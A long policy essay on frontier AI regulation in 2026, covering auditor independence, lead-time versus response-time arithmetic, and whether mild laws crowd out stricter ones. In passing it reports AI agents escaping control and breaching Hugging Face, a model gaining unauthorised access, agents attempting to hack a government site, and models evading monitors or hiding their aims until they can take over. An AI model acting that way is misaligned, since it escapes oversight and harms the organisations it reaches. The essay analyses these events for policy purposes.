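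Stan reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord are due to announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and that they aim to have independent board members meet by the end of January to review compliance. The companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors, whom they will choose themselves.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement could lead auditors to report falsely. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, and each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the readings rechecked. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories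 they audited polluted less.

The six companies could copy this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Rechecking an audit would be harder than rechecking chimney smoke, which a second inspector can measure again. Two AI auditors might disagree because nobody has settled what to measure. It would also be hard to find enough auditors who understood a new architecture and had not recently worked for the company that invented it.

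A government could do the checking itself. The US has a testing centre for this purpose in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

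Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether politics had affected its conclusions.

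## Whether rules that react come too late

Better auditors would tell officials more about AI systems, but officials might still learn of a danger too late to stop it. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk therefore think the policy core is the wrong main defence. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some harms from AI would be irreversible.
2. Incident reporting, monitoring, liability and similar rules act only after harm or a warning.
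3. The warning may never come, or people may ignore it or receive it too late.
4. These rules therefore cannot be the main defence against irreversible harm.

### Where the argument comes from

Before anyone had proposed laws for advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that existential risks can't be managed by trial and error. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines them as risks that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People have survived wars, epidemics and industrial accidents many times, and have learned to manage them with an approach Bostrom summarised as "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". That is also a fair description of incident reporting and liability. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be left to learn, so governments would have to foresee the danger and pay to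 prevent it.

One of his examples is the first atomic bomb, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not safely test this, so they did the calculations first and concluded that it would not happen. They could do this because they understood the physics fairly well, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an advanced AI system.

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could blame it on criminals or on the system not being clever enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. Scientists still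 disagree about whether a laboratory leak started the COVID-19 pandemic, but the possibility did not lead to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives an example of a failed repair. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA never regained contact, so it could not send a fix. Courts and regulators help society correct its mistakes, and a large enough catastrophe could disable them too.

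### What economists say about irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how much preserving it will be worth. If the development is irreversible, waiting has an extra benefit, because the decision-maker can use what they learn in the meantime. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value.

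The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to allow a new kind of AI system. In this invented example, the system has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of $10 billion, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of $40 billion. Allowing it now has an expected value of $5 billion (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). If the government waits a year, the benefits fall to $8 billion, but research will have shown whether the system is safe. The government would then allow the system only if it was safe, for an expected value of $7.2 billion (0.9 × 8). Waiting is better, even though allowing the system now also has a positive expected value.

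This result depends on the government learning something during the wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But much of what people know about AI comes from building and using it. If a year's delay taught the government nothing, waiting would be worth only $3.2 billion (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 40), and the government should allow the system now. The case for learning by experience is therefore strongest for small trials that people can stop, and weakest when the trial itself could cause the irreversible harm.

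Strict rules can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that a policy may require investments that nobody can later put to another use. People can also die if the rules delay a medical discovery.

Martin Weitzman (2009) added a warning about averages in his work on climate change. If the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets bigger, the rarest and largest losses can dominate the expected total. These invented figures for a single year show how:

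| Loss | Chance per year | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.08% | $800 million |

If the policy core prevented every loss in the first two rows and none in the others, the number of disasters would fall by 96% but the expected loss by only 20%. A government could therefore have an excellent record on AI accidents and still have reduced the risk only slightly.

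William Nordhaus (2011) disputed Weitzman's result that the expected loss can be infinite, arguing that it holds only under special conditions. Nobody knows how quickly the chance of an AI disaster falls as the size of the disaster grows, so the table shows what could go wrong with relying on the core, but not how likely that is.

### Rules that change behaviour before anyone is harmed

The first premise is hard to deny because it is only that some harms would be irreversible. Even someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about misaligned AI can accept that people might use AI to start a pandemic.

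The second premise is too strong. Companies may take more care because they expect to pay or be embarrassed later, as the petrol station owners in Michigan and the water suppliers in Massachusetts did. Whistleblowers can also report a danger before it hurts anyone, and large developers in California must publish a safety framework even if nothing has gone wrong.

These effects are weaker for a catastrophe. A firm that could not pay the damages has too little to lose, and a company that has never seen a certain kind of disaster may not expect to pay for one. The evidence from petrol stations and water suppliers also concerns problems common enough for researchers to count.

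Lawmakers could make part of incident reporting apply before anyone is harmed. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a safety case limited to the gravest threats, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have 24 hours after discovering it to tell a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. The agency could also investigate the cause and make other developers fix the same weakness.

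This definition of an incident would work for almost any architecture, because each document would contain claims about a specific system. It would also make the developer decide in advance what would count as an incident. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, although he notes that companies could write similar documents for internal ones.

### How governments responded to the warnings of 2026

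In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to earlier warnings about AI as "a collective shrug". The response to the Hugging Face incident a year later was much bigger. Soares called the incident a warning shot and a reason not to make AI models smarter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In the following months, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, US agencies published their practices for handling incidents, and the EU's AI Office demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner has raised AI safety at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, warning that incidents like the Hugging Face one are likely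 to recur, according to a report summarised by Uuk.

So at least one serious warning came before any catastrophe, and governments noticed it. But the incident did not cause everything that followed. President Trump had already signed an order in June for the government to examine the most advanced systems before their release, and the AI Office was already due to receive its enforcement powers in August.

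People also disagreed about what the incident meant. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the disclosure suited OpenAI because investors take stories about its models' danger as evidence of their power. People who see an incident as marketing or an ordinary bug have little reason to change the law in response.

Earlier signs had produced much less reaction. In April Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos had gained unauthorised access during internal use. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company found out after a researcher eating lunch in a park got an email from the model. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening there "for a while" and that staff always tried to fix the causes. The event that got governments' attention had an outside victim that had already gone public. If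 the first event with an outside victim had been a catastrophe, the earlier signs would have done little good.

### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the first recognisable warning and irreversible harm. Response time is how long people need to detect the warning, report it, decide what to do and do it. Reacting works only if the response time is shorter than the lead time.

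If a company takes 60 days to detect a warning and 15 to report it, and the government takes 180 to decide and act, the response takes 255 days. The 2026 timeline is similar. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the companies that signed the accord are due to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, about eight months later. The agents took only about six weeks to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems.

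Detection can account for much of the delay in responding to an incident. AI agents tried and apparently failed to hack a website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce, an independent research organisation, reported this to the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. Transluce suspects, but is not confident, that the agents were OpenAI's.

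The ozone layer shows that a slow response can still be quick enough. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from the chemicals in fridges and spray cans could destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. But this was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with them, pointed out that bromine is almost 100 times as destructive as chlorine. If industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, scientists and governments working at the same speed could have faced a catastrophic ozone hole in the 1970s, with no time to prepare.

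In a simple model, irreversible harm is equally likely on each day after the warning until it happens, and it comes after *L* days on average. The chance that a response taking *R* days finishes in time is then e^(−*R*/*L*).

| Average lead time | 255-day response | 60-day response | 7-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 87% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1 year | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 90 days | 6% | 51% | 93% |
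| 14 days | Almost 0% | 1% | 61% |

These are the chances once there has been a warning. If only half of catastrophes give one, every figure has to be halved.

The reporting deadline matters least in this example, though legislators have argued a good deal about such deadlines. Cutting it from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten the response from 255 days to 243. Halving the time the government takes to decide and act would save 90 days.

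A seven-day response would require continuous monitoring and someone already authorized to stop the system. This is possible when the people who notice the problem also control the computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, contained its July incident within about an hour. Nobody could do the same for thousands of copies of an open-weight model on private machines.

A regulator that has the authority to act may not use it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were 132 days apart. The Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, but it did not do so until three days after the second, when many other countries had already acted.

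### Gradual progress

People could have a long warning before a catastrophe if AI systems improve gradually, argues Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He expects AI systems to take on longer and more important tasks one step at a time, so if companies fail to make them safe, people should see accidents of growing size well before an AI system could kill everyone. Barak accepts that people might explain these failures away, but says humanity would then have missed many chances.

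Yudkowsky replies that people can learn from their failures only until "failure kills the observer", and that approaching that point gradually does not remove it. A system too weak to take over has a reason to behave well whatever its aims, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it could win. Another participant in the discussion added that if AI systems learned to hide their aims long before they could take over, researchers could study only those too weak to hide them. Barak thinks it very unlikely that several generations of systems would all hide their aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

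The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Barak so far. Models from several companies visibly misbehaved while they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. But some newer models are better at recognising tests and evading monitors, so later warnings may be harder to see.

Barak's argument assumes that future systems will be scaled-up versions of today's. He admits that he could be wrong if superintelligent systems required a completely different approach, though he thinks the danger would then be further away. This is a problem for supporters of the policy core, because their best reason for expecting a warning assumes that the architecture won't change, and they chose architecture-agnostic rules mainly because it might.

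Yudkowsky points out that France made a similar mistake before the Second World War. It took the warning of the First World War seriously and built the Maginot Line, a chain of strong forts along much of its border. But in 1940 German forces attacked differently, coming through the forested Ardennes more quickly than French commanders had thought possible.

### A sudden change of design

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes a change that would leave very little time to react. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that researchers will eventually discover a learning method like the human brain's. His main evidence is that people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. The instructions for building such a brain also fit into a fairly small genome, so the design can't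 be too complicated.

Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level system of this kind on roughly one gaming graphics card, perhaps in a couple of weeks. Once the design did anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, meaning much better than people at nearly all thinking. He estimates that the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take zero to two years. Tens of thousands of groups might be able to train such a system.

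Most of the policy core would have little to apply to in the scenario Byrnes expects, where superintelligence arrives while the developers are still testing and exploring, before they release the system or even use it much themselves. There would be no customers to report incidents, no post-market monitoring and nobody to sue. A small team might include no whistleblower. Because the system would keep learning, it could fail a test for a dangerous skill and learn that skill later.

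A response time of 255 days leaves limited time for a warning to appear, even in the slow version of this scenario. If the change took two years, the first recognisable warning would have to come within the first 475 days. If it took one year, the warning would have to come within 110 days, and if it took less than 255 days, no warning would be early enough. Byrnes also expects the design to look unimpressive for most of this period, so a warning near the start is unlikely.

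These figures are one researcher's guesses. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His prediction that language models would remain ordinary research tools also looks weaker than it did in 2025. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of something that might have a simple solution nobody had found, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. But the proof doesn't rule out a much cheaper design, and AI systems that are good at research might find one sooner.

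Lead times could also shrink without a new design. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up research, institutions will not have time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

Byrnes's scenario is a serious problem for many stricter rules too. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky calls for a law to stop AI capabilities growing before they reach superintelligence, and his outline starts with expensive specialised chips. That could work against systems that need huge data centres, but not against one that somebody could train on a gaming computer. Byrnes thinks it would help only marginally if governments knew where all the big data centres are and what they are running. He puts more hope in safety research that starts before the new design looks important.

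So the fourth step of the argument can be right even if no other law would be a good main defence. If dangerous systems remain expensive, governments can add rules that apply before training or release. If such systems become cheap very suddenly, both the core and those stricter rules would probably fail, and people would depend on defences they had already built.

### Preparing for a warning

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines several possible warnings, including epidemics caused by AI and attacks on infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none would lead to an adequate response. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* is more hopeful, arguing that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker, but it adds that hardly anyone is planning what to do when one comes.

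Yudkowsky and Soares agree that preparation matters. They point out that after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. A shock can help whichever plan is ready get adopted, whether the plan is good or bad. For AI, a useful plan would specify which events should stop a test or a release, who can order the stop, and what evidence would allow work to resume. If a legislature settled these questions in advance, officials might need days instead of months to decide and act.

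### When each rule acts and which harms it suits

The rules in the policy core take effect at different times, so it is misleading to call them all reactive.

| Rule | When it can first help | Harms it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before release, or during development if it covers internal use | Dangers that the company already knows how to test for |
| Outcome-based standard | Before release, if somebody can measure the result in advance | Frequent failures that tests can reproduce |
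| Whistleblower protection | When an employee notices a danger | Dangers that managers ignore or hide |
| Monitoring | Once the system is in use | Faults that appear only across many cases |
| Incident reporting | After a near miss, if the law covers those; otherwise after harm | Failures that could happen again elsewhere |
| Liability | Beforehand, if the company expects to pay; otherwise after harm | Losses that victims can prove and the company can afford |

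Reactive rules can all help with harm that is severe but recoverable, such as a cyberattack that shuts down ten hospitals for a week. Most harm from AI so far has been of this kind or milder, and for such harm a response that takes several months is bad but can still be useful.

The core is most useful against irreversible harm when smaller failures with the same cause happen first and leave enough time to act on them. This would be the case if AI agents exceeded their permissions more and more seriously over several years, but not if a secret group used AI to make a biological weapon.

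## Whether a minimal core blocks stronger rules

The policy core does least against irreversible harm, where rules that apply before training or release could protect people better. If passing the core made those stricter rules harder to pass, an effect called crowding out, people could end up less safe than if the government had held out for the stricter rules. Passing the core could also make stricter rules easier to pass, because legislatures often build strict laws on mild ones.

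### How a weak rule could get in the way

Crowding out could happen in four ways:

- Lawmakers and voters feel that the problem is solved. Once companies have to publish safety frameworks, a legislator may see no need for licences.
- Political effort runs out. Legislatures have limited time and campaigners have limited money. As Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September, not one of those 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.
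- A weak national law overrides stronger local ones, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2003 California banned marketing emails to people who had not agreed to receive them. Congress then passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such emails until the recipient objects. It overrode most of California's ban on the day the ban was due to start.
- Companies defend the rules they have adapted to. A developer that has hired a department to write yearly reports has a reason to oppose a new system that makes the department useless.

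But companies that have adapted to a rule sometimes want more regulation, because they want their rivals to bear the same costs. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, eight years after the United States banned the chemicals from most spray cans.

### Experiments on support for stricter policies

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested whether a mild climate policy weakens support for a strict one. The strict policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, and the mild one was a "nudge" that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they chose another.

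In an experiment with 201 people, 70% of those who could only accept or reject the tax supported it. Among those who could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. A larger repeat of the experiment found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which could have been due to chance. In another experiment, the green nudge cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, while a nudge about retirement savings had no effect. The mild policy therefore had to address the same problem as the tax to reduce support for it, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not fully explain the drop.

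Experts reacted similarly. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when the researchers asked about it first, and 59% did when they asked about the nudge first.

The final experiment suggests a remedy. Support for the tax was 60% when people considered the nudge first, but 72% when the researchers also told them how little the nudge would achieve. The nudge stayed about as popular as before.

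Voluntary promises by companies can have the same effect as nudges. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning that companies had adopted fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues (2017) reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies had joined.

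Companies can take advantage of this. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, presents a mathematical model in which a firm regulates itself to forestall public rules if a regulator is present. The White House accord on AI fits both findings well, since its six signatories include most of the leading American developers and signed while Congress was considering legislation.

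These experiments measure opinions a few minutes after people hear about a policy, but a legislature may return to a subject for years as new evidence arrives. Even surveys do not always find crowding out. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2021) told some Americans about solar geoengineering, a possible way to cool the planet without cutting emissions, and found that this made them more willing to support a carbon tax, perhaps because the idea alarmed them. An incident report that frightened people could similarly increase support for stronger AI rules.

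### Drugs and chemicals

A core could lead to stronger rules by producing evidence, training officials and creating an agency that can take on new powers. US drug law developed this way. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly punished false labels and contaminated products. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining supply, but their main legal ground for seizing it was that it was called an "elixir" but contained no alcohol. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

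The FDA's experience helped Congress write those laws, but moving from labelling rules to safety checks before sale took 32 years and a disaster. That path would not help against a disaster that nobody could recover from.

US chemical law stayed weak for longer. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without new safety tests. The law also made it hard for the Environmental Protection Agency to use its plentiful evidence and expertise. In 1989 the agency banned most uses of asbestos, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. Congress did not remove that requirement until 2016.

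### How much crowding out a government could accept

The invented losses from the earlier comparison of policies can show when a government should hold out for a stricter rule. If scaling continues, the loss is 70 with neither policy, 40 with only the core, and 20 with licensing, whether or not the core is in force. Suppose licensing has a chance *q* of passing if the government does not adopt the core. The expected loss without the core is then 70 − 50*q*. With the core, the loss is at most 40, even if the core makes licensing impossible, so holding out is better only if *q* is above 60%.

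The answer changes if the core does little about the harm in question. Suppose it reduces the loss only from 70 to 65. A core that made licensing impossible would then be a mistake whenever licensing would otherwise have had more than a 10% chance of passing. If licensing had a 30% chance without the core, a core that cut that chance below about 22% would do more harm than good.

The less favourable numbers are probably more accurate for irreversible harm, so it matters a lot whether strict rules ever had a realistic chance of being adopted.

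### From SB 1047 to three state laws

Stronger rules nearly became law in California. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers assess their most expensive models, add reasonable safeguards and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. This is a crowding-out argument against a strict law.

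No state had a core at the time, so a core cannot have blocked SB 1047, unless the voluntary promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 count as one. Strict rules were losing support for other reasons too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed state rules because it feared they would slow AI development.

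California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experience could inform a federal law.

New York offers the best evidence of crowding out. Before California acted, New York's legislature passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban. California's law gave Governor Hochul a milder text to copy, but she might have weakened or vetoed the bill anyway because the industry opposed it. New York's final law is also stricter than California's in some ways, such as its shorter reporting deadline.

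### Attempts to override the states

In 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republican lawmakers tried again that November to block enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Neither attempt would have replaced the state laws with comparable federal safety rules.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the main state safety laws into federal ones and given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). In return, it would have overridden state laws for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept this pre-emption, according to LawAI, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's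 Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the minimum standards set by the states into a federal maximum.

The draft also corrected some weaknesses in the state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a reportable incident did not require anyone to have been harmed, and its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the damage to come from a single incident. This is one way a core can lead to better rules: lawmakers had existing state laws to improve on.

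Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days after a full one. It limited pre-emption to state rules on catastrophic risk that covered transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. ARI was still unhappy because the states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up.

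The July bill's coverage thresholds would also have been a weakness after a paradigm shift. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a federal official could raise the thresholds. The summary mentions no power to lower them. The bill would not have covered the 40-person firm that built a dangerous system with a hundredth of that computing power, and it might also have stopped California from extending its own law.

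In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill could prevent stronger regulation. Auditors could have certified themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have considered the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, users and the public. The department could never have set standards for auditors or for what counted as safe, and the bill would have overridden state laws, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

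Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft's pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

### Three proposals before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

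| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
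| Stricter state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling".

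But most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

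In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan is much stricter than the draft his company had circulated a month earlier, which would have made models hard to block.

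The waiting period would deliberately create some lead time. It would still be much shorter than the 255-day response in the earlier example, so officials would need the power to extend it if they found a problem. Like other rules tied to new models, it would also be hard to apply to a system that improved a little every day.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the government to regulate in the industry's interest. A large company might welcome strict rules because it can afford them and a new competitor cannot. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a firm earning $50 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

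European privacy law shows that this can happen. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. They also found that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining the most.

Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited audits to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said this would let smaller companies spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. But the exemption would also cover a small firm that learned to build dangerous systems cheaply. Duties that cost little, such as reporting serious incidents and not punishing whistleblowers, could apply to everyone without giving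 large companies much of an advantage. It is harder to design licences that avoid favouring large companies, so the charge of capture is stronger against strict rules than against the core.

Amodei's financial interest is a good reason for lawmakers to get advice on the details of his plan from people who don't work for the leading companies, though it doesn't show that the plan is wrong.

### Why the sequence of events cannot settle the question

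A strict state bill failed in 2024, a milder law passed in 2025, and two other states followed. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals, which included licences and limits on the pace of development. None of the three would override stricter state laws, though the main federal bill in July would have. On its face, the milder state legislation looks more like a step towards stricter rules than an obstacle to them. At the least, it did not stop politicians from proposing stricter rules.

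But these are only proposals, and Congress has passed none of them. AI agents also broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026, and AI systems became far more capable. Those events might have led to the same proposals even if California had done nothing. In September, a coalition of groups asked the Senate for binding standards in a letter published by ARI (2026), citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as its reasons.

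The state laws might even have held back stronger legislation. If California had had no law when the incidents began, its legislature might have passed a bill like SB 1047 again, and the governor might have signed it. Democrats still proposed strict bills after the White House accord, but the accord may have led some Republicans to think legislation could wait. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without these measures, and three states that partly copied one another are too few to compare usefully with the rest.

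### Clauses that reduce the danger

Lawmakers can write a core that is less likely to block stronger rules. The simplest protection is a clause saying the federal law does not override stricter state laws. If a bill cannot pass without some pre-emption, the law could leave state duties in force until the federal replacement is working, and then override them for a fixed period. Later lawmakers can undo even a good clause. US law has long let California set stricter limits on car pollution than the rest of the country, with federal permission, but in 2025 Congress cancelled several of those permissions.

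Review dates can make it easier to strengthen a law. The 1987 ozone treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but it also required governments to review the limits at least every four years from 1990. That year they agreed to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

A review should leave the existing rule in force if lawmakers fail to agree. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An AI law could instead have a licensing requirement start on a set date unless the legislature voted to stop it. Opponents would then need a majority to block the stricter rule.

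The agency in charge should be able to lower the coverage thresholds as well as raise them, so that it can regulate cheap but dangerous systems without a new statute. It should also publish each year what the core cannot prevent. Hagmann and colleagues' final experiment suggests that people who know how little a mild policy achieves can support it and still want a stricter one.
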